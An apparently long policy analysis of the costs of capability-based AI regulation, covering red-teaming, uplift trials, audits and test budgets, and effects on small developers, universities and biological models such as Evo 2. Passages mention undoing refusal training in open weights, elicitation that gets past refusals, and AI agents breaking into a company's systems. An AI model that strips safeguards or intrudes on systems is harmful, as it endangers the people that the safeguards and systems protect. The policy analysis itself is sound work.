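Testing humans for comparison can cost far more than running the model. RE-Bench, another METR test, has seven research problems with a limit of eight hours each. One pass through them by a model costs between $140 and $840 in chip time, by Hugging Face's figures. The human comparison took 71 attempts by experts, which would cost almost $57,000 at eight hours per attempt and $100 an hour. But METR only has to pay for this once, because it can use the same baseline for every model it tests afterwards.

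### Expert red-teaming

Red-teamers look for whatever a fixed test might miss. They may be crowd workers, who need little training, or specialists in a field such as virology. Specialists are harder to find, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees said some fields have only a few suitable people in the world. A good team also needs people who know how to attack AI systems. A developer may therefore have to wait for the right people even if it can afford them.

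The cost of testers' time is roughly the number of testers multiplied by their hours and hourly pay. Five people working 20 hours each at $100 an hour cost $10,000. Ten specialists working a full week at $200 an hour cost $80,000. At the same rate, a developer that hires ten specialists in each of four fields for two weeks would pay $640,000. These rates are illustrative, and the totals leave out the staff who plan the sessions and interpret the results.

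Marking the results can be expensive too. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that in First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished mathematics, 30 experts reviewed 39 proofs, with two or three experts on each. That makes 78 to 117 reviews. If each took four hours at $100 an hour, the marking cost $31,000 to $47,000 for four AI systems, and the organisers would have to pay again to mark each new system's proofs.

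Developers can also use one model to attack another, which takes far less human time. Some of the Ada Lovelace Institute's interviewees hoped this would replace much manual work, while one considered automated evaluations more superficial. Automated attacks are better suited to cases where software can recognise a success, such as a program that breaks into a server, than to biology, where an expert may have to judge whether the model's advice would work.

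Much red-teaming tests whether a model's safeguards can withstand an attack. A developer can do this testing after it knows that a regulation covers the model, so the money spent on it is a compliance cost.

### Trials with human participants

Benchmarks and red-teaming don't measure how much a model helps an ordinary person. Even if a model can describe the right laboratory procedure, a beginner may not know what to ask or may make mistakes at the bench. Researchers can measure how much the model helps by running a trial in which they randomly choose which beginners get to use it.

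*Frontier AI Regulation* and similar proposals are concerned with this kind of help, but few people have tried to measure it. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or were very short. The paper's own trial had 153 participants in a physical laboratory, and the researchers describe it as the largest public trial of how language models affect beginners' performance in sensitive areas of biology.

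A rough budget for a trial of this size might look like this. All the rates and hours are assumptions, not figures from the researchers' accounts.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' pay | 153 people × 40 hours × $25 | $153,000 |
| Laboratory supervisors | 612 hours × $75 | $46,000 |
| Materials and space | 153 people × $1,000 | $153,000 |
| Design, preparation and analysis | 5 researchers × 6 months × $15,000 | $450,000 |
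| Total | | About $800,000 |

Doubling each participant's hours would raise the total to about $1 million. A small pilot would be much cheaper, but chance would have a large effect on the result. Suppose 10 per cent of beginners can complete a task without a model. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, a trial needs about 60 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a model raises this to 30 per cent. It needs about 200 in each group to detect a rise to 20 per cent. A trial with 153 people could therefore detect a tripling of the success rate but would probably miss a doubling.

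Time is as much of an obstacle as money. The trial tested models from mid-2025, but the paper appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer ones. A company could not wait that long before every release. If legislators defined a capability threshold by how much a model helps beginners, a developer would in practice have to estimate that effect from faster, cheaper tests, which would have to be checked against occasional trials.

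### Independent audits

An auditor may read a company's records, check how it reached a test result or run the tests again. The cost of checking records is mainly the auditors' time. Again using assumed hours and rates, three auditors working for four weeks at $250 an hour would cost $120,000, while one auditor working for two weeks at $200 an hour, for a much smaller developer, would cost $16,000. If the auditors repeat the tests, either they or the developer must also pay to run them.

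Getting access to a model can take longer than the audit. Evaluators told the Ada Lovelace Institute that some developers gave them everything they needed and others refused to help. Whether they got access often depended on their relationship with the company.

Audits are usually a compliance cost, but they would become part of the evaluation cost if a law required independent confirmation that a model was below the threshold. Even developers of harmless models would then have to pay an auditor.

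### How spending changes the result

For the hardest tasks, a model's score depends on how much the tester spends. An unusually clear example is a set of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose in August 2026. All of them were open at the time, so a model can't have memorised the answers. It has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Software can then check every step, so human markers can't disagree about the answers.

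Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, for $218 and $247. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

An accounting mistake showed that the spending limit affected how many conjectures Astra solved. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran until they had cost between $545 and $572. Astra solved a third conjecture in the extra time, at a cost of $405, but the researchers left it out of the score because it was over the limit. The run's official cost of roughly $20,000 matches the intended limit of $300 per conjecture, but at Astra's true prices the attempts cost about $37,000.

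Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then made further attempts with larger budgets and different agent software. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures at least once, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000. The three extra solutions therefore cost about $200,000, or $67,000 each, compared with about $10,000 each in the original run.

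If a law covered any model that could solve at least 5 per cent of these problems, the threshold would be four solutions. Astra would have fallen short of it in the $20,000 test and met it in the $220,000 one. The agent software also varied, so the change was not due to money alone. But every solution to the three extra conjectures cost more than $300, so a tester who kept to the original limit would have missed all three.

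Luck also played a part. Astra solved two of the conjectures in only one of three attempts at each. If a model solves a problem one time in three on average, a tester needs eight attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it succeed. Eight attempts at all 68 conjectures, with a limit of $600 per attempt, would cost up to $326,000. Most of that money would go on problems the model can't solve. Epoch AI made 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without a single success.

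Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. The list includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it does not show what Astra could have done with a larger budget.

A capability-based law would therefore have to set a spending limit for the test as well as a score. A low limit would let developers predict the price of the test, but the test would miss abilities that a richer user could draw out of the model. Without a limit, a developer could never be sure that it had spent enough. Epoch AI's $300 limit was reasonable for comparing models, but a regulator would need to base its own on what a determined attacker could afford.

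### Where prices are heading

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) collected current and past prices for running benchmarks and found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. But the price of running the most advanced models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered.

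If a test costs $1,000 today and both trends continue, the prices would change like this:

| What the tester runs | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced model at the time | $1,000 | $3,000 to $18,000 | $9,000 to $324,000 |
| A model that only matches today's score | $1,000 | $100 to $200 | $10 to $40 |

The highest figure is unlikely, since few testers would pay it and developers would look for savings. Whether the cost rises or falls matters more, and that depends on how the law sets its capability threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, later developers whose models just reach it can run the test for very little. If officials keep raising it to follow the leading models, the cost of a test is likely to rise too, mainly for companies that already spend tens of millions of dollars on training.

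As capabilities get cheaper, more models will also reach a fixed threshold, so the total cost of testing could rise even as the price of each test falls. In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) put the cost of evaluating AI capabilities thoroughly at millions of dollars a year. He pointed out that the first people to look for a new capability pay the most, and that many users can afford the same capability soon afterwards.

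Falling prices affect how much a tester should spend. One of Astra's proofs cost $617. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, the same result would cost between $62 and $123 a year later, although part of that fall would come from newer models. A tester who budgeted only what an ordinary user could afford at release might therefore miss a capability that ordinary users could afford to use within a year.

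## How the costs fall on small companies

Premise 4 of the objection is that evaluation costs burden small organisations and academics most. If a thorough evaluation costs a company $1 million whatever the model, it adds 0.2 per cent to a $500 million training budget, 2 per cent to a $50 million budget and 20 per cent to a $5 million one. A company with the smallest of these budgets might have to train a weaker model to pay for the evaluation.

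### When the bill is fixed

A company has to pay the full cost of testing only if no cheaper test can show that the law doesn't cover its model. A cheaper test is often enough for a weak model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from some that a data analyst could do to others that require ten years of cybersecurity experience. It also describes simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to break into, or about 20 hours of a human expert's time. A model that fails nearly all the easiest short tasks has little chance of completing the 32 steps.

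Suppose a first round of cheap tests costs $10,000, and only models that it can't clear go on to the $1 million evaluation. If q is the probability that a model has to go on, its developer pays on average:

$10,000 + q × $1,000,000

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Training budget | Probability of a full evaluation | Average bill | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 100% | $1,010,000 | 0.2% |
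| $50 million | 50% | $510,000 | 1.0% |
| $5 million, ordinary model | 5% | $60,000 | 1.2% |
| $5 million, unusually capable model | 100% | $1,010,000 | 20.2% |

A small company whose model passes the first round pays $10,000, or 0.2 per cent of its budget, the same share as the largest developer pays. The burden is heavy for a small company whose model is too capable for a cheap test to clear.

This saving depends on the law accepting the cheap test. If every developer had to use the full set of tests to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developers of all the $5 million models would pay the 20 per cent bill. Even with the cheap test, one in 20 of the ordinary models still needs the full evaluation, so some developers pay more than the average.

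### European privacy law

Evidence on how regulation affects companies of different sizes has to come from older laws. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, limits what companies may do with personal data and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of global revenue.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, video hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. They visited more than 27,000 leading websites repeatedly during 2018, appearing to be users in France, and recorded each site's suppliers. A week after enforcement of the GDPR began, websites were using 15 per cent fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, which benefited Google and Facebook. In advertising, which regulators watched most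 closely, the use of suppliers fell by 24 per cent and concentration rose by 25 per cent.

Small suppliers lost ground here because of their customers' choices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because they offered a better product or lower legal risk. If legal risk was the reason, a small supplier could have lost business despite complying just as well as Google.

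By the end of 2018 both measures had returned to their earlier levels overall, although in advertising ties were still 6 per cent lower and concentration 6 per cent higher. The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators issued few fines that year, and none in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided they could relax. Websites' use of suppliers had also been growing for years, and the study had no clean comparison group.

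The evidence on profits is less settled. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022), a working paper, reported that profits fell by 8 per cent at firms exposed to the GDPR and by almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected. In the published version, Frey and Presidente (2024) put the fall in profits for technology firms at 2.1 per cent and found no fall in sales. The two figures cover different groups of firms, but the gap is a reason to be careful with the earlier figure.

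GDPR compliance costs also rose with company size. Surveys cited by MIT Sloan put them at $1.7 million for small and midsize firms and up to $70 million for larger ones. A company paying $70 million spends about 41 times as much as the smaller firm, so compliance takes a smaller share of its revenue only if that revenue is more than about 41 times as large.

### A French threshold at 50 employees

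Exempting small companies also has costs. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, measured them in France, where many labour laws start to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. Among other things, the firm must then set up a health and safety committee, a profit-sharing plan, and a works council that represents the staff and has a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll.

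Many French firms stopped growing just below the 50-employee threshold, according to tax records covering all firms in the country from 1995 to 2007. Firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size the following year 12 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for firms with 47 employees and 2 per cent for firms with 52.

The number of firms normally falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as firm size increases. In France, the curve drops at 50 employees and then continues at a lower level. From the size of this drop, Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3 per cent tax on wages.

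To their surprise, the estimated fixed cost was negative, at −0.941 times one worker's annual pay. They suggest that the paperwork may help firms run more efficiently. In units of one worker's pay, the total cost for a firm with n employees is therefore:

0.023 × n − 0.941

This comes to 0.21, or 0.4 per cent of the wage bill, for a firm with 50 employees, and to 10.6, or 2.1 per cent, for a firm with 500. Among the firms that had to comply, the larger ones bore a heavier burden relative to their wage bills.

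Small firms gained from the exemption. They avoided the duties, and they paid lower wages because larger firms were hiring less. The economy as a whole lost, because some of the most productive firms stayed too small and unemployment rose. Garicano and colleagues estimate the loss at 3.4 per cent of GDP, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely.

In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen studied the same threshold and found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below it. They estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5.4 per cent. The rules reduced only incremental innovation. A firm willing to grow past 50 employees had reason to try for a major breakthrough, because growing to just above the threshold would bring all the duties and little extra profit.

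### American firms by size

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, found that the share of spending that goes to compliance does not simply fall as companies grow, as it would if the costs were mostly fixed. They rated 19,636 job tasks by how closely each related to regulation, then combined the ratings with data on jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces from 2002 to 2014. On average, a firm spent between 1.34 and 3.33 per cent of its wage bill on compliance, depending on how broadly they defined compliance.

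The share rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. Mid-sized firms spend a 47 per cent larger share than the smallest firms and an 18 per cent larger share than the largest. The largest firms' share is therefore about 25 per cent higher than the smallest firms' (1.47 / 1.18 = 1.25), contrary to the simple claim that small companies spend a larger share than large ones.

Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions for small businesses, and the fall to fixed costs, which large firms spread by employing specialists. They found no evidence that uneven enforcement played a role.

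The result is weak evidence about a law without exemptions, because US lawmakers already exempt small firms from many requirements. It covers only existing firms, so it leaves out any company that never opened because compliance would have cost too much. It also doesn't separate out the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems to follow them, which may be the hardest part for a new company.

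### What carries over to AI

All these studies concern compliance costs. A French firm can count its staff to find out whether the 50-employee rules apply, and a website can easily tell whether it has European visitors. Finding out costs almost nothing in both cases, so the studies can't show what happens when it is the main expense.

Headcount is also a poor measure of an AI company's size. A start-up with 40 employees may spend more on computing than a manufacturer with 500 spends on wages, so the American peak at 500 employees does little to identify which AI companies would pay most. The burden peaks there because companies of that size have outgrown the exemptions but can't yet spread the cost. A small developer whose model is too capable for a cheap test would be in a similar position.

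The French result suggests that developers would hold their models just below a capability threshold. Unlike keeping a company at 49 employees, holding back a dangerous capability makes people safer, as long as the developer isn't just lowering the test score.

Customers might also behave as websites did under the GDPR. A bank choosing between a large developer with published test results and a start-up with an uncertain legal position may pick the large developer to be safe. An official finding that the rules do not cover the start-up's model would remove that reason for choosing the large developer.

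### Which small developers a capability trigger would reach

Many small AI companies build products on models that other companies train and run. A trigger aimed at model developers would not necessarily affect them, but it could affect start-ups that train their own models, firms that fine-tune open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), and the companies that publish open-weight models.

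Training a capable model no longer takes an enormous amount of compute. The table uses training compute estimates that Epoch AI published in May 2026 and each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The last column assumes that 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, the 2024 price given by Foley & Lardner.

| Model | Publisher | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score | $1 million evaluation as a share of computing cost |
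|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | 5% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | OpenAI | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Moonshot | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | 17% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 with a fifth of the compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative. The last three models all have open weights and used less compute than the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a capability threshold at GPT-4's level would have covered all three.

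The last column overstates the burden, because the price of one training run leaves out staff, failed experiments and earlier models. A cheap model can also come from a rich company. For example, a $1 million evaluation would add 20 per cent to the computing cost of gpt-oss-120b, but OpenAI could easily afford it.

Fine-tuning a model is much cheaper than training one from scratch. If a firm spends $20,000 adapting a model that is already above the threshold, and the law treats the result as a new model, a $1 million evaluation costs 50 times as much as the fine-tuning. Most of these evaluations would only confirm what the original publisher already knew, though they would be more useful where a firm had added a dangerous skill to the model.

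Some firms might instead remove a safeguard. AISI warns that people who have the weights can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. A capability trigger wouldn't detect this change, because good elicitation already gets around refusals, so the model would score about the same before and after.

A small company can also use someone else's large model to make a smaller one that keeps much of its ability. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists several ways to do this at a fraction of the original cost. In distillation, for example, developers train the small model on the large one's outputs. A company that has never paid for a large training run could therefore own a model above the threshold.

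Running the tests may be the easy part for a company that publishes open weights. AISI estimates that one run of its 32-step attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Ten runs with the DeepSeek model would cost about $12, not counting the expert work of building the test.

Compliance could be much harder for a company that publishes its model's weights. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users, block harmful requests, ban people and withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded open weights, the publisher permanently loses the ability to do these things. If the law required such safeguards, the publisher could comply only by keeping its weights private, which might mean giving up its business.

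### How soon a fixed threshold would reach them

Legislators might choose a capability threshold that only the leading companies can reach at first. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The gap on Epoch's index was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With that lag, an open-weight model would on average cross a fixed threshold about four months after the first closed model did.

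The lag depends on what people measure. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. In hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released during most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in October 2026.

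OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. A rough extrapolation from a lag of six to seven months suggests that an open-weight model would match its hacking ability in March or April 2027. However, AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jumps by closed ones, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models.

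Some open-weight publishers, such as Alibaba, are large. But once a model above the threshold is available to download, any firm can fine-tune it. Training a comparable model from scratch also gets cheaper over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling the training compute would. At that rate, a capability that requires a $50 million training run today would require a $5 million one in about 30 months, even if computing prices stayed the same. The $1 million evaluation would rise from 2 to 20 per cent of the training budget, unless it became cheaper too.

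Legislators could spare small companies by raising the threshold every year. This makes sense if the capability has become less dangerous, for example because software companies have fixed the flaws that a model can find. It makes less sense for help with a pathogen, which is no less dangerous when more companies can provide it.

### Whether size should excuse a developer

People who want to exempt small companies worry about competition and waste. If only large developers can afford testing, a capability-based law could protect them from cheaper rivals. At AISI's prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about one seventieth as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6, though it is a weaker model. Customers would lose a lot if evaluation costs drove publishers of such models out of the market. Open weights also let people run a model privately, adapt it and study its inner workings. Maldonado calls rules that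 cover harmless models a "compliance tax" on developers who pose no catastrophic risk.

The opposing view is that victims suffer the same harm no matter who trained the model. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. An attacker would not need much money or a large company's help to do the same.

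A company's size affects the risk from a model it runs on its own servers. If one user in a million wants to carry out a serious attack, a service with 10 million users has about ten such people and a service with 10,000 users probably has none. But attackers can look for the provider with the weakest safeguards, so a small service may attract more than its share of them. Company size hardly affects the risk from open-weight models, since a company with 20 employees can publish a model that millions of people download.

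Small companies may also have less reason to be careful. A company with $5 million in assets can't pay for $500 million of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it would deter a large developer.

People disagree about whether open weights help defenders enough to outweigh the risk. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as criminals can.

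The case for leniency is much stronger for evaluation costs than for compliance costs. An expensive test of a harmless model benefits neither the small company that built it nor the public. If tests show that a model is dangerous, the company's size is no longer a good reason to excuse it. The company may be unable to afford the safeguards, and legislators then have to decide whether to help pay for them, stop the release, or allow it without them, as an exemption based only on company size would.

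## Universities and specialised scientific models

According to premise 4, evaluation costs also burden academics most. That can be true only if universities build models that a capability threshold would cover. They rarely build general-purpose models that capable, because they lack the computing power. Biological models need much less computing power, and university scientists help to build some of the most capable ones.

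### General-purpose models

In a 2024 survey, a typical academic AI researcher could use about four AI chips at a time, and 85 per cent of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Allen and Taufer (2026) cite these figures in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* and add that Epoch AI found no notable AI model from a university that year. Companies produced nearly 90 per cent of the year's notable models.

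*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers 5,889 papers accepted by eight leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper also used four chips. The true number may be higher. Only about one paper in six gave a figure, and 46 per cent of the authors whose answers could be compared with their papers had used more chips than they reported.

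The surveyed researchers spent a median of 123 days on a project. Four Nvidia A100s, the most common chip in the papers, perform about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in that time if they run at full speed. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model that outscores GPT-4, took more than 300 times as much training compute.

The spending gap is just as wide. In the latest survey of US computing departments that award doctorates, a department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million a year on research of all kinds. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). At that rate it spends $45.5 million in about ten hours, though some of that goes to serving customers.

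If a university did have to pay for a thorough evaluation, the cost would strain its computing research budget. Allen and Taufer looked at 146 leading US research universities. In states covered by a federal programme to make their research more competitive, the median university spent $6.1 million a year on computing research, compared with $14.9 million in other states. A $1 million evaluation would take 16 per cent of the median budget in the first group and 7 per cent in the second.

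Shared national computing could let universities train larger models, but probably not frontier ones. The US National Science Foundation awarded $35 million in September 2026 to set up an operations centre for a permanent national AI research resource. At 2024 prices, the whole award would pay for a single training run of only about a third of 10^26 FLOP.

Academics are more likely to reach a capability threshold by fine-tuning an existing model than by training one from scratch. Only 13 per cent of the papers that Hao and colleagues studied were about the main training run, while 36 per cent were about adapting a model afterwards. Suppose a graduate student downloads an open model that is already above the threshold and fine-tunes it in 20 different ways to compare the results. If the law treats each version as a new model and requires a $1 million evaluation of each, the tests would cost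 $20 million, even though most of the versions would never be released.

### Evo 2

A biological model learns from data such as DNA or protein sequences. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that about half the models in its database design proteins or small molecules, and that a smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens. These predictions can help people develop vaccines but also raise concerns about misuse.

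Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit in California, developed it with Nvidia and scientists from Stanford, Berkeley and the University of California, San Francisco. They released it in February 2025 and described it in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026). They trained it on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, from over 128,000 genomes. In tests on variants of BRCA1, a gene associated with breast cancer, it predicted with over 90 per cent accuracy which mutations were harmless and which might cause disease, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025).

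Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, so by the usual approximation its training compute was 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold, but far more than an ordinary university group can get. Training took over 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips and several months. If we assume three months at $2 per chip per hour, the computing cost about $9 million. The university scientists had access to that much computing only because they worked with a well-funded institute and a chip maker.

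A $1 million evaluation would have added about 11 per cent to this cost. A company might recover the money from customers, but the Arc Institute gave away the model's weights, code and training data.

It can also be hard to find out what a biological model can do. In August 2026, The New York Times (2026) reported that Arc Institute scientists had used Evo to design new viruses that infect only bacteria. They made 285 of the designs in the laboratory, and 16 worked. An outside chemist, Oliver Crook, cautioned that these viruses were very similar to natural ones. The experiment still showed that the model could help produce a complete working genome, which multiple-choice questions could not have established.

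Laboratory tests of this kind are slow and expensive because scientists have to make long DNA molecules and insert them into living cells. Evaluators cannot test the most dangerous capabilities this way, since nobody can safely make a dangerous pathogen to check whether a design works. They have to rely on indirect evidence from computer tests instead.

Evo 2's developers carried out their own risk assessment. They left pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the training data. Tina Hernandez-Boussard, a Stanford professor of medicine, and members of her laboratory helped them plan responsible development and release. Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that when the developers later prompted Evo 2 for sequences from the excluded viruses, it produced only random DNA.

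Hernandez-Boussard co-authored the research, so her advice was not an independent audit. The test also applies only to the released version, and anyone can download the weights and train the model further.

Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the scientists' caution in the New York Times article, partly because they "don't get any guidance from anywhere". The US National Institutes of Health introduced a policy against high-risk experiments that summer, but the policy prohibits computer-based research only if it involves an "entity of concern". According to Hanke, experts have not agreed on how to judge the danger of an AI-designed virus. They would need to agree before a capability-based law could set a threshold.

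### A lower compute threshold for biology

The US government first tried a compute threshold for these models. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to report their tests and security measures to the government. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release.

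The lower threshold makes sense because a biological model can perform very well in its own field without the broad training a chatbot needs. Even Evo 2 used only about 2 per cent of 10^26 FLOP, so the general threshold would not have covered it.

The table's estimates of training compute come from two comparisons. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2's compute at about 150 times AlphaFold's and twice ESM3's. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts xTrimoPGLM-100B's at six times the order's threshold.

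| Model | What it works with | Approximate training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Protein shapes | 1.5 × 10^22 | 0.15 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein sequences | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 1.1 × 10^24 | 11 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 2.2 × 10^24 | 22 |

Pistillo and colleagues argue that compute thresholds let regulators target dangerous models without burdening academic institutions. That depends on how high the threshold is, since 10^26 FLOP exempts every university but 10^23 FLOP would have covered Evo 2 and its academic developers.

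The threshold would also have been a crude guide to capability. AlphaFold, whose creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, is far below it. Epoch AI found that the leading protein language models, which learn general patterns from protein sequences, use about ten times as much training compute as more specialised biological models. A single threshold could therefore cover a large model with no dangerous skill and exclude a smaller one built for a more worrying purpose.

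Leaving pathogens out of Evo 2's training data would not have brought the model under the threshold, but it could have kept the model outside a law triggered by capability.

The phrase "primarily on biological sequence data" is also hard to apply, because whether a model meets the threshold can depend on how regulators measure its data. Suppose a developer trains one model on Evo 2's 9.3 trillion nucleotides and 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text. If regulators count each nucleotide as one token, biology makes up 82 per cent of the data. If they measure storage, biology makes up only 22 per cent, far below the threshold, because a nucleotide takes two bits and a text token takes about four bytes.

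Even if the law specified tokens, a developer could add 10 trillion tokens of text. Biology would then fall to 44 per cent of the total, and the compute threshold would rise a thousandfold, even though the model had learned from the same amount of DNA.

The wording also leaves out models that learn mainly from other biological data, such as images or three-dimensional protein structures. Epoch AI's database puts Evo 2 in the same "general-purpose" category as frontier language models, which shows how blurred the boundary is between biological and general-purpose models. A capability trigger would avoid the question of what counts as biological data, but legislators would have to define the dangerous skill and say how to test for it.

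### Where research exemptions end

Legislators can also spare academics by exempting research. The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

Under these rules, the graduate student with 20 fine-tuned models could compare them and publish the results without having to evaluate any of them. If a spin-off company offered one of the models to customers, that model would lose the exemption. This would be true even if the company charged nothing, because the Act also covers models that a business supplies free of charge.

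It is less clear what happens when a university publishes a model's weights. The university may earn nothing from them, but it cannot ensure that others use them only for research. The Arc Institute made Evo 2 available to everyone and worked with Nvidia to include it in BioNeMo, Nvidia's software for biology. The institute would therefore have trouble arguing that the model's sole purpose was scientific research.

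Rules that exempt a model until its release do little about accidents or theft during development, and a biological model may be as dangerous in a university laboratory as in a company's.

As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a model, the recipient would take on the developer's duties.

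A law firm's analysis on Mondaq said that universities would be exempt only if they did not later transfer the rights to a company. The March text, however, moved the duties to the recipient without saying that the university would lose its exemption.

According to LegiPlex (2026), a service that tracks bills, the amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became law on 27 March 2026 with neither rule in its exemption. The act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research in the state. The law takes effect in January 2027.

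Dropping the transfer rule may have left a gap. The amended law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Suppose an exempt university trained such a model and sold it outright to a company, which used it without further training. Read literally, the definition would not include the company.

This gap hardly matters now, because the law applies only above 10^26 FLOP and universities do not train models that large. The exemption would matter more under a capability trigger, and it would cover only some of the partners in a project like Evo 2. Stanford and Berkeley are universities, but the Arc Institute is a separate nonprofit and Nvidia is a company. Even if universities were exempt everywhere, the Arc Institute would still have to pay for any tests.

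### Academics who use other people's models

AI laws affect most academics as users. In the papers that Hao and colleagues studied, Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most common. Almost half the papers were about running existing models. Researchers often need a model's weights to study or adapt it.

Open biological models are useful in the same way. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year after release, describes two teams that used the model, though few such teams could have trained it themselves. One tested it on genetic variants in farm animals. The other adapted it to study how DNA folds, and the adapted version, Evo2HiC, runs around 500 times faster.

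In an August 2024 article for *Fortune*, Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that California's SB 1047 would harm open-source AI and, with it, university research. She objected to holding developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and to requiring developers to be able to shut a model down. Companies might stop publishing models that students and researchers needed. University of California faculty and students raised similar concerns about open models in a letter that summer.

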